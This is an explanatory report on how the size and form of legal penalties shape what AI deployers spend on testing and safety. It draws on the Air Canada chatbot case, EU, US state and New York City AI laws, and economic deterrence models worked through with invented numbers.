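# How the size and structure of legal penalties affect what AI deployers spend on safety

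## The four kinds of legal penalty a deployer can face

Companies that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems can owe money when a system harms someone or when they break a rule about how to use it. A court may base the amount on a particular victim's loss, a statute may set a flat amount for each person, or a regulator may impose a fine that goes to the state. A company that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to prevent it, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes liability as a direct financial incentive to look for risks and test for them before release. The strength of that incentive depends on who can demand the money, what they have to prove, and how the total grows with the number of people affected.

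A retail chain receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that scores each applicant. The chain is the deployer, the organization that uses an AI system on customers, applicants, patients or the public. The software company that built the tool is the developer. Statutes define these roles differently. The EU AI Act's *Article 26*, which lists deployers' duties under the European Union's general law on AI, applies to anyone who uses a high-risk system under their own authority in a professional setting. The act calls a developer a "provider", and a company that commissions a tool and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is narrower, and treats a business as a deployer only if the tool materially influences a decision about someone's job, education, home, credit, insurance, health care or public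 benefits. Many chatbot companies are both developers and deployers.

Pre-deployment testing covers every check the chain makes before its recruiters start using the tool's scores. The chain could run last year's applications through the tool and compare the scores of men and women, or pay an outside auditor to do so (a bias audit). It could also let the tool score applicants in one shop for a month while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. A company launching a chatbot would add red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Safety investment is everything a firm spends to reduce harm from a system, including testing, training recruiters, reviewing rejections by hand and monitoring the tool once it is running. A penalty can raise safety investment without increasing testing, for example if the cheapest way to avoid the penalty is to print a notice.

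### Actual damages

Actual damages compensate a victim for harm proven in court. The injured person brings the claim, must prove it, and receives the money. The court sets the amount to put the victim where they would have been without the wrong, so it depends on the victim's loss, not on the firm's size or what it saved by skipping a test. Ordinary liability insurance usually covers these damages, unless the firm caused the harm on purpose or the policy excludes the activity.

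The best-known AI example is a small case involving Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Air Canada's policy, on a page the answer linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the refund, and still had not received it after three months of emails, though an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

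In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's misleading statement about bereavement fares. Moffatt had to establish that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance cost them money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36, and the bereavement fares would have cost C$979.48 with taxes, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest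 and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The award covers Moffatt alone and doesn't reflect what it would have cost Air Canada to check the chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, or how many other customers got the same answer. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, argued the case without a lawyer and waited 15 months for C$650.88. Most people would probably have given up earlier. The expected penalty matters for the airline's budget, and it equals the size of the award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

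A rejected job applicant has more at stake than Moffatt did, but less evidence. Applicants seldom see the score a tool gave them, and they would have to show that they lost the job because of an error or bias in the tool, not because another applicant was stronger. If they prove this under discrimination law, they can recover lost wages worth many times Moffatt's award. Courts in the United States and some other countries can also add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter serious misconduct. Lawyers might ask for them if emails showed that the chain knew its tool marked down older applicants and kept using it. Some US states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so the firm has to pay them itself.

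### Negligence and strict liability

The tribunal in *Moffatt* applied negligence, under which a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a firm pays no matter how careful it was. A firm's test records are evidence of care in a negligence case and may spare it from paying at all, but under strict liability testing helps the firm only to the extent that it prevents harm.

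Europe has moved towards strict liability for software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That standard is objective, so a manufacturer that never looked for a defect cannot use its own ignorance as a defence. Courts must also presume a defect, subject to rebuttal, if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

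The directive makes deployers liable less often than its breadth suggests. Liability falls mainly on manufacturers and importers. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it develops the software for its own use, has it made and puts its own name on it, or substantially modifies it and then puts it into service. A retail chain that uses a purchased tool as delivered normally does none of these. The directive also compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and lost or corrupted private data. An applicant whose only harm was losing a job because of a faulty score would have to sue under another law.

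Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then need to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder than meeting a strict liability standard while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies to test more, much as it has in computer security. Showing negligence is somewhat easier because, according to Anat Lior of Drexel University, courts need not always examine a model's inner workings. If an autonomous car runs a red light, for example, a judge may infer fault from that alone.

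*Moffatt* largely fits Lior's description. Air Canada supplied no information about what kind of system its chatbot was, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal found a lack of reasonable care because the airline could not explain why customers should double-check one part of its website against another. The tribunal did not discuss testing. A deployer with a decent record of tests might have had an answer, though it might still have lost. If other courts reason the same way, negligence will work rather like strict liability for plain errors, and testing will protect a deployer mainly by catching errors before customers do.

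### Statutory damages and class actions

Statutory damages are an amount set in advance by statute, which the firm owes to each victim or for each violation. The victim sues and keeps the money, as with actual damages, but does not have to prove the size of the loss. Legislatures tend to use them for real wrongs where the loss is hard to value in money, as Illinois did in its law on fingerprints and face scans. Insurance is less certain to cover statutory damages than actual damages, because coverage depends on the wording of the policy and on whether a court regards the fixed sum as compensation or punishment.

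California brought this kind of penalty into AI law with Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, programs that keep up a humanlike social relationship with a user. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is a machine when users might otherwise be misled, and must maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The penalty is a hybrid because the plaintiff must have suffered harm but need not put a figure on it.

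In a class action, one person or a few sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge first decides whether the claims are similar enough to be heard together. If they are, one judgment or settlement binds the whole group, except members who opt out. A class action has no penalty scale of its own, but multiplies whichever kind of damages the members could have claimed alone. The members share the money after the lawyers take their fees, and insurance applies as it would to the individual claims, up to the policy limit.

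If 10,000 customers had each lost what Moffatt lost, a class award would come to about C$6.5 million, which would pay for a lot of chatbot testing. But each customer would have to show that they had read the wrong answer and relied on it, and judges often refuse to join claims that depend on such individual facts. A fixed sum per person removes much of this difficulty. Suppose a statute gave $1,000 to every applicant whom an employer scored without a required notice. The retail chain's 10,000 applicants would be owed $10 million, and the main question, whether the chain gave the notice, would have the same answer for all of them. California's injury requirement brings back some of the individual questions.

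Class actions also change who enforces the law, because a lawyer has much more reason to take 10,000 claims worth C$650.88 each than to take one. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that with Congress in gridlock, firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general".

### Fines and other civil penalties

A civil penalty is money a firm owes the state, and is usually called a regulatory fine when a regulator imposes it. An agency or an attorney general brings the case and must prove that the firm broke a rule. No victim needs to come forward, and victims get none of the money. Under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, ordinary penalties go to the state's general fund. Fines the European Commission's AI Office imposes under the AI Act go to the EU budget. Many legal systems forbid insurers to pay fines,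 or leave it unclear whether they may, on the view that a penalty does not deter if someone else pays it.

Legislators set the maximum for these penalties in two main ways. Colorado sets it per violation, at $20,000, and counts every consumer or transaction as a separate violation. The earlier maximum was $2,000, according to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* amendments. If the retail chain failed to tell 1,000 Colorado applicants that it was scoring them by machine, it could face penalties of up to $20 million. The EU ties the maximum to turnover. Article 99, in the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, allows fines on deployers of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a chain with €2 billion in sales, that is €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face whichever figure is lower, so a company with sales of €5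 million risks at most €150,000.

These are maximums, and the chance of paying them can be slight. Under Colorado's new law, if a cure looks possible, the attorney general must first send a notice of violation and can sue only if the firm has not fixed the problem within 60 days. Firms that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly lose this protection, and the cure provisions expire in 2030. The legislature gave the state's department of law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time post. A deployer reading the bill would reasonably expect few cases.

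Most fines are conduct-based, so breaking a rule triggers them even if nobody is hurt. Actual damages are harm-based, because they compensate for an injury. A chain that never tests its tool but by luck harms nobody pays no actual damages, though under a law that requires an audit it owes a penalty from the first day. A chain that completes the audit can still turn away qualified people and owe them damages. In Colorado, compliance with the new law is expressly no defence to a claim under other laws.

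In practice, harm-based and conduct-based penalties overlap. When European authorities set a fine under the AI Act, they consider how many people were affected and how badly, along with the firm's precautions, its cooperation, and whether it reported the breach itself. The Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules, so breaking a conduct rule can make a harm-based claim easier to win.

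### Penalties in AI law as of December 2026

The largest fines in AI law do not yet apply to the retail chain. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the act's Annex III, which include employment. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a chain that installs its tool in 2026 and leaves it unchanged may stay outside them. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that duties to disclose certain uses of AI started on schedule, on 2 August 2026. National authorities received their enforcement powers the same day, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes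 that enforcement can begin in practice only where countries have set those authorities up. Banned practices carry a separate, higher tier of fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

The Product Liability Directive is days from taking effect. Its original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date to 8 December, so the directive now also covers products placed on the market on 9 December.

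Texas House Bill 149, which has applied since 1 January 2026, bars the use of AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, among other things. The state's attorney general enforces it, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Legislature adopted Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill HB 149* notes a 60-day cure period. The amounts in the table come from a law firm summary, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*.

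| Law | Trigger for a deployer | Amount | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Breach of duties on instructions, human oversight, monitoring and logs | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | 2 December 2027 (including hiring); 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Failure to disclose certain uses of AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | As above | 2 August 2026 |
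| European Union, Product Liability Directive | Damage from defective software, if the deployer counts as its manufacturer | Victim's proven losses, with no fixed maximum | Injured persons | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| Colorado General Assembly, SB 26-189 | Missing notices, records, data correction or human review | Up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney general only | 1 January 2027 |
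| Texas HB 149 | Use of AI with a prohibited intent | $10,000–12,000 if curable; $80,000–200,000 if not; at least $2,000 a day if it continues | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Injury from a breach of companion-chatbot rules | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injured users | 1 January 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Use of a hiring tool without a recent bias audit, or without notice to candidates | Up to $500 at first, then $500–1,500; each day without an audit counts separately | City consumer protection department | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |

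Only New York City's law penalises a deployer directly for skipping a test, and its penalties are the smallest in the table. A chain that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe at most $44,000 for the missing audit. The AI Act places most testing duties on developers and requires deployers to supervise and monitor the systems they use. Some deployers, chiefly public bodies, lenders and insurers, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they use a high-risk system. Article 99 does not include that duty in its list of breaches that carry the €15 million fine, so the penalty is left largely to national law.

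Colorado has moved away from testing. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), the state's 2024 act required deployers to run risk management programmes, carry out yearly impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act that replaced it requires notices, records and human review. In Texas, by contrast, a company that discovers a violation through its own tests, including red-teaming, is not liable for it if the company also substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

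The new Colorado law may still keep pressure on both the retail chain and its vendor. In a discrimination suit over an automated decision, the court divides fault between deployer and developer, and any contract clause that makes one of them pay damages for the other's discriminatory acts is generally void. The chain therefore usually can't use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the vendor. It can insure against that liability, because the law expressly leaves insurance claims unaffected.

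All the American entries also depend on whether federal law overrides them, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has passed no general preemption statute for AI. Axios describes the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, as the main AI-specific federal law so far. The Trump administration has issued an executive order challenging state AI laws, which Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists among the uncertainties for businesses. Such an order can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold money from them, but it cannot repeal a state statute. The main test so far has been in Colorado, where Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the suit. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce that act while its replacement was pending. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act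 Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the lawsuit could still delay the new law beyond 1 January 2027.

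## How large a penalty must be to pay for testing

A firm has a financial reason to spend another dollar on testing if doing so reduces its expected penalties by more than a dollar. Economists have built most of the theory of deterrence on this comparison. Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* made the expected penalty central to the field, and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School worked out much of the corresponding theory for accidents. Economists can calculate the penalty needed if they know how much harm the system could do, how often the firm would have to pay for that harm, and how quickly testing reduces the risk. For AI systems, all three are usually guesses, so the example below uses invented numbers.

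### The basic calculation

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) surveys the theory, starting with someone choosing how much to spend on care. Let x be a firm's spending on testing, and q(x) the chance that a defect reaches users anyway. More testing lowers q, but by less and less, because a sensible firm runs the most productive checks first. If the defect would do harm worth h, the total expected cost to society is x + q(x)h. This is smallest when −q′(x)h = 1, where the last dollar of testing prevents one dollar of expected harm.

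The firm instead minimises x + q(x)L, where L is the amount it expects to pay once a defect is out. It therefore tests until −q′(x)L = 1. If L equals h, the firm chooses the amount of testing that is best for society. Strict liability with full compensation makes L equal to h when every victim collects. Negligence can produce the same amount of testing if courts demand the socially best level of care. A firm that meets that standard owes no damages, and spending less would leave it worse off because it would have to add damages to its costs.

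Suppose the retail chain is about to launch a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. A defect would cost 10,000 customers $200 each, or $2 million in all. Without testing, the chance of a defect reaching customers is 20%, and testing lowers it along the curve q(x) = 0.2·e^(−x/100), with x in thousands of dollars. The total cost to society, also in thousands, is then:

x + 0.2·e^(−x/100) × 2,000 = x + 400·e^(−x/100)

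The total cost of testing and expected harm is smallest where 4·e^(−x/100) = 1, so x = 100 × ln 4, or about 139. The chain should therefore spend $139,000 on testing, which cuts the chance of a defect from 20% to 5%. That brings the total to $239,000, compared with $400,000 if the chain doesn't test. Another $100,000 of testing would prevent only about $63,000 of expected harm.

If the chain expects to pay L thousand dollars for a defect, the same steps give x = 100 × ln(L/500). The chain does no testing when L is 500 or less, because the first $1,000 of testing lowers the chance of a defect by about 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $1,000 to the chain only if a defect would cost it at least $500,000.

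Customers can also punish a careless firm by going elsewhere. In Shavell's analysis, firms take the right amount of care without any liability if customers can see how risky each firm's product is. If customers know only the average risk across the market, a firm can't charge more for being safer, and without liability it takes no care. Few shoppers know how thoroughly a retailer tested its chatbot, and the people a hiring tool rejects are not its customers. For many deployers, the legal penalty is therefore a large part of the incentive to test.

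### When most victims never sue

Now suppose that one customer in ten sues and each recovers $200. The chain pays $200,000 for $2 million of harm. With no testing, its expected penalty is 20% of that, or $40,000. The first dollar of testing saves it only 40 cents, so it spends nothing on testing (x = 0). For errors by AI systems, the share who sue is probably lower than one in ten, because rejected applicants seldom see their scores.

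Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should raise damages to make up for the missing claims. If a firm pays for only a share p of the harm h it causes, damages should equal h/p, because p × h/p = h. With p at one tenth, each customer who sues should receive $2,000, which is $200 in compensation plus $1,800 in punitive damages. A thousand such awards total $2 million, and the chain again spends $139,000 on testing.

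On this view, a court should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the firm had a significant chance of escaping liability. That conflicts with existing law, under which courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. A firm would owe a large multiple of the harm for a billing error that few customers notice, but usually no punitive damages for an outrage that every victim reports. Polinsky and Shavell allow a possible exception for malicious acts, where the damages are meant to take away a gain that society doesn't count as a benefit. They also doubt that punitive damages are a good way to punish companies, because the cost often falls on shareholders and customers instead of the employees who were to blame. This weakens the case for punitive damages as retribution more than as deterrence, provided that managers care about the firm's losses.

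A class action can push the expected penalty too high. Suppose a statute gives each of the 10,000 customers $1,000, and their lawyers have a 50% chance of winning. The chain then expects to pay $5 million for a defect, so x = 100 × ln(5,000/500), or about 230. It spends $230,000 on testing, which lowers the chance of a defect to 2%. The last $92,000 of testing prevents only $60,000 of harm, which economists call over-deterrence. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the statute should have set damages at $400 per person, which is the $200 harm divided by the one-half chance of winning.

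In this example, over-deterrence wastes less than under-deterrence. Testing plus expected harm costs $270,000 under the class action, compared with $400,000 when only a tenth of customers sue. But an excessive penalty can stop useful launches. Under the class action, the chain expects to pay $330,000, including damages, so it would drop a chatbot worth $300,000 to it even though a well-tested one costs society only $239,000.

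Dividing harm by p gives the right penalty only if p stays the same however much the firm tests. In a negligence case it may not, because test records also help the firm's defence. Testing then saves the firm money both by preventing some defects and by helping it win some of the suits over the rest. Shavell explains in his survey that firms facing uncertain courts tend to take more than the best level of care, as a margin against a judge's mistake, if such mistakes are fairly small. Also applying the full multiplier would push testing further past the optimum. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, compared several ways of setting penalties and found that the standard formula generally fails under two of them. The best penalty is never higher than the formula gives under one, but can be higher or lower under the other.

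The US Constitution also limits the multiplier. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer discovered that his new car had been repainted before he bought it, which lowered its value by about $4,000. The jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages after hearing that BMW had sold roughly a thousand such cars, so it more or less applied a multiplier. Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million, and the US Supreme Court struck down the reduced award. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court added that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) then barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case,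 which comes close to rejecting the rationale for the multiplier.

A ratio of nine to one allows total damages of ten times the harm, which is just enough if one victim in ten sues. If only one in a hundred sues, the formula requires $20,000 for each customer who does. The ratio would cap each award at $2,000, so a hundred customers would collect $200,000 in total, and the chain would go back to doing no testing.

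### Firms that cannot pay

Once damages exceed a firm's assets, increasing them further makes no difference to the firm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In his model, a firm under strict liability takes no care if its assets are low enough, and more care as they grow.

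Suppose a start-up with $500,000 in assets launches the same refund chatbot and faces the same class action. Customers could win $10 million, but the start-up can lose only its $500,000. With a 50% chance of that loss, its expected payment for a defect is $250,000. This is below the $500,000 needed to make testing worthwhile, so x falls from 230 to 0. Raising the statutory sum from $1,000 to $10,000 per person would leave x at 0, because the start-up still could not lose more than $500,000.

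The start-up pays for testing out of the same assets it would use to pay damages. If it later loses everything in court, the money it spent on testing would have gone to the victims anyway. The first dollar of testing therefore costs the start-up only about 90 cents, according to the formula in Shavell's survey. That dollar saves it 50 cents, so the start-up still does not test.

Limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes full care avoids liability altogether. Suppose courts require $139,000 of testing, and every victim of a firm that tests less sues and wins. If a firm with assets of y thousand dollars, where y is above 500, tests less, its testing and expected liability together cost at least 100 + 100 × ln(y/500) thousand dollars. That minimum equals 139 when y is 736, so a firm with slightly more than $736,000 will do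 the full testing, although it could not pay for $2 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would spend only about $39,000 on testing.

Shavell considered several remedies in 1986 and found drawbacks in all of them. The law could extend liability to a richer party with some control over the risk, for instance by making a large retailer liable for a start-up's tool. That gives the retailer a reason to demand tests, but it also means more litigation. Criminal penalties can deter people with nothing to lose financially, but they are expensive for society to impose. Requiring a minimum level of assets keeps out firms that could never pay, but Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it may also exclude some firms whose product is worth the risk. Compulsory insurance encourages care only if insurers can observe it.

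Another remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm, due whether or not anything goes wrong. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 in assets creates a 1% chance of $1 million in pollution damage. It couldn't pay the $1 million, but it can easily pay a tax of $10,000. For an AI system, the tax authority would have to estimate the probability of harm.

The largest AI companies have far more money than the start-up, but the worst harms people fear from their systems are also far larger. To indicate the scale, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States about $16 trillion. He proposes that if one of these firms causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the others should cover the rest. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by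 measures such as computing power and AI revenue. Competitors would then have a financial reason to watch one another and share safety tools.

A firm may be less careful if others pay for its failures. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible firm spend all its own money first, although he worries that this could destroy a company whose expertise is needed after the disaster. The rule would barely change the firm's own incentive to test, since it can still lose no more than it has. Any extra testing would have to come from pressure by its rivals, who could apply it only if they could find out how well the firm tests.

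### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to charge firms for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Under his proposal, a victim of a small accident could win punitive damages if the accident pointed to a risk of harm too large to insure or compensate. Suppose an AI agent disrupts a company's computers and does $1 million of damage, and experts conclude that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected value of the larger harm is $10 million, so adding it as punitive damages would bring the total to $11 million. A big developer could pay that much, but it couldn't pay $100 billion if the larger accident happened.

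Economists have traditionally opposed this kind of award, holding that punitive damages should not depend on harm that might have happened. *On the consideration of potential harm in the award of punitive damages* reports this view but finds an exception when courts use smaller multipliers for larger harms. The traditional view makes sense if firms pay for large accidents when they occur, because charging for the possibility as well would count the same harm twice. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm, which is the case Weil has in mind.

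A more serious objection is that firms may learn to prevent only the warning signs. A developer could train its agent out of the small, visible failures that lead to lawsuits and leave the underlying problem in place. The public would then lose its early warnings and still face the risk of catastrophe. Weil agrees that this could happen, and he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of reducing the small harm would also reduce the large one. The punitive award should be high if a fix that halves the small accidents also halves the chance of catastrophe, and there should be none if the fix leaves that chance unchanged.

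This would stop courts from rewarding cosmetic fixes, but it would be hard for them to apply, because a judge or jury would have to estimate how two risks change together when one of them has never materialised. Weil also accepts that his scheme deters only catastrophes linked to smaller, more likely accidents. Executives who expect no near misses have no punitive damages to fear, and he has said he isn't sure any politically realistic policy would do much about such risks.

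### Fines for skipping a test

Suppose a regulator requires the retail chain to run the $139,000 test, would fine it $1 million for skipping the test, and has a 20% chance of finding out. The expected fine for skipping is $200,000, so testing is cheaper, as it would be with any fine above $695,000. New York City's daily penalties for using an unaudited hiring tool would take about three months to reach $139,000 even if the city caught every offender, although a bias audit may well cost less than the chain's test.

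The $1 million fine doesn't get the start-up to run the test. The start-up can pay only $500,000, so its expected fine is $100,000, which is less than the test costs. The regulator can fix this by inspecting often enough to raise the chance of detection above 28%, which makes testing the cheaper option. It could also refuse to let the chatbot launch without a test report, in which case the size of the fine would hardly matter.

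Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between liability and regulation on whether firms or the regulator know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the first factor favours liability. A deployer normally knows more about its system than an official does, and a regulator that misjudges the curve might demand a $300,000 test where $139,000 would do. The other factors give liability less support. Many deployers are small and may be unable to pay for the harm, many victims never learn that an AI system was involved, and a lawsuit over a $200 loss can easily cost more than the loss. Routine inspections also cost money, including at firms that would never have harmed anyone.

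*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone when the regulator lacks full information and injurers sometimes escape suit or can't pay. A required test sets a minimum even for firms with few assets, while liability gives a firm with an unusually dangerous system a reason to do more.

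van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion about the most capable AI models, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. A person whose bank login is stolen may never discover that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think it unfair, and some harms, such as interference in an election, don't fit easily into a claim for injury or property damage. Lawsuits do have advantages in a field that changes fast. Courts can judge precautions case by case without waiting for a new rule, and van der Merwe and colleagues think that many courts in many states are harder to lobby than one agency. In American negligence cases, as under the EU's Product Liability Directive, breaking a safety rule strengthens the victim's claim, so a testing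 requirement can raise the expected damages of a firm that ignores it. Following the rule is seldom a complete defence.

Unlike strict liability, a fine for skipping the test doesn't make the chain pay for harm done by a chatbot that passed. A chatbot that passes the $139,000 test still has a 5% chance of doing $2 million of harm, or $100,000 on average. If the chain owes nothing after passing, it will launch any chatbot worth more than $139,000 to it, even though the test and the expected harm together cost society $239,000. Negligence law has the same weakness.

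### Which results depend on the curve

The table gives the chain's position in each case, and the start-up's where noted.

| Situation | Expected payment if a defect reaches users | Testing | Chance of a defect | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for all harm (the social optimum) | $2 million | $139,000 | 5% | $239,000 |
| One victim in ten sues for actual damages | $200,000 | $0 | 20% | $400,000 |
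| One in ten sues and receives ten times the harm | $2 million | $139,000 | 5% | $239,000 |
| Class action, 50% chance of $1,000 per person | $5 million | $230,000 | 2% | $270,000 |
| Same class action against the start-up | $250,000 | $0 | 20% | $400,000 |
| $1 million fine for skipping the test, 20% chance of inspection | None (expected fine of $200,000 for not testing) | $139,000 | 5% | $239,000 |

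The figures of $139,000 and $230,000, and the results in which deployers spend nothing on testing, depend on the assumed curve, which makes even the first checks fairly expensive for what they achieve. If instead a few cheap checks catch many defects, so that q(x) = 0.2/(1 + x/20), the best amount to spend on testing is about $69,000. If one victim in ten sues, the chain spends about $8,000, and the start-up facing the class action spends about $12,000. Both now do some testing, though still far too little. This curve may be more realistic for errors as easy to catch as Air Canada's.

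The chain may also have to choose between buying the whole $139,000 test and buying nothing. It then compares that price with the saving from cutting the chance of a defect from 20% to 5%. The test pays for itself once the chain expects a defect to cost it about $925,000. A larger penalty has no effect on testing until it raises the expected cost of a defect to that figure, at which point the chain buys the whole test.

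Other results hold for any curve on which testing steadily reduces risk. A higher expected penalty never leads to less testing, the multiplier brings the firm back to the social optimum if p is fixed and the firm can pay, and damages beyond a firm's assets don't lead to more testing. Comparing a $200,000 expected fine with a $139,000 test doesn't require the curve, but the regulator needs to know it to judge whether that test is the right one to require. All of these results assume that the firm fixes the defects it finds, and that finding them does not itself increase what it might have to pay.

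## Which penalties reward looking for defects, in economic models

Testing lowers risk only if the firm acts on what it learns, though the calculations so far treated the reduction as direct. A lawyer may also use the test results later to show that the firm knew about a defect and launched anyway. Some penalties therefore encourage firms to look for defects, while others of the same size discourage it.

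### Strict liability and negligence

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that strict liability leads firms to gather the socially best amount of information about how dangerous their activities are. The retail chain's refund chatbot can illustrate why, using new invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chatbot has a defect that would cost customers $2 million. A $50,000 test would show for certain whether the defect is there, and a repair would cost $500,000.

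Repairing the chatbot without testing it isn't worthwhile, because the repair costs $500,000 and the expected harm is only $400,000. Testing costs $50,000, and there is a one-in-five chance that the chain will then have to pay for the repair, so the average total is $150,000. Under strict liability, a chain that launches without testing expects to pay $400,000 in damages, so testing saves it $250,000. To set the damages, the court only has to know how much harm the chatbot did.

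Now suppose the chain is liable only for negligence, and the court judges it by what it knew at launch. Without a test, its only precaution was a $500,000 repair to prevent an expected harm of $400,000. Skipping that repair was reasonable, so the chain owes nothing even if the defect later appears. If the chain tests and finds the defect, it has to make the repair, because ignoring a known $2 million defect would clearly be negligent. The chain therefore spends $150,000 on average if it tests and nothing if it doesn't.

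The chain again has an incentive to test if the court also asks whether a reasonable firm would have run the test. A chain that skipped a test worth $250,000 to society was negligent for that reason alone, and can expect to pay $400,000. American negligence law usually covers what a firm should have known. But this standard is harder to apply, because the court has to work out what the test would have cost and what it would have found.

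The victim also has to show that the missing test would have made a difference. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, argues that this requirement will often defeat negligence claims against AI developers, because nobody can trace an error through a model's inner workings to a check the developer left out. Testing would be worth its cost to the chain only if victims won at least 37.5% of the time.

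Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks Weil underestimates the courts. Judges have often relaxed the burden of proof where it would shut out a whole class of deserving victims. When a manufacturer fails to give a warning, for example, many courts presume that the user would have heeded it. In a 1998 case a federal appeals court went further and accepted a finding of causation because the defendant's negligence had raised the chance of exactly the kind of accident that happened. If judges treat missing AI tests in the same way, a firm that skips them can't rely on the victim's lack of evidence to avoid liability. Judges have not yet done so often enough for a deployer to be sure that they will.

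### Higher penalties for knowing violations

Many laws penalize a firm more heavily if it knew what it was doing. Punitive damages often depend on what the firm knew, and Colorado's new AI law denies the 60-day cure period to firms that knowingly violate it. Such rules discourage a firm from launching a product with a defect it has already found, but they can also discourage it from looking for defects in the first place.

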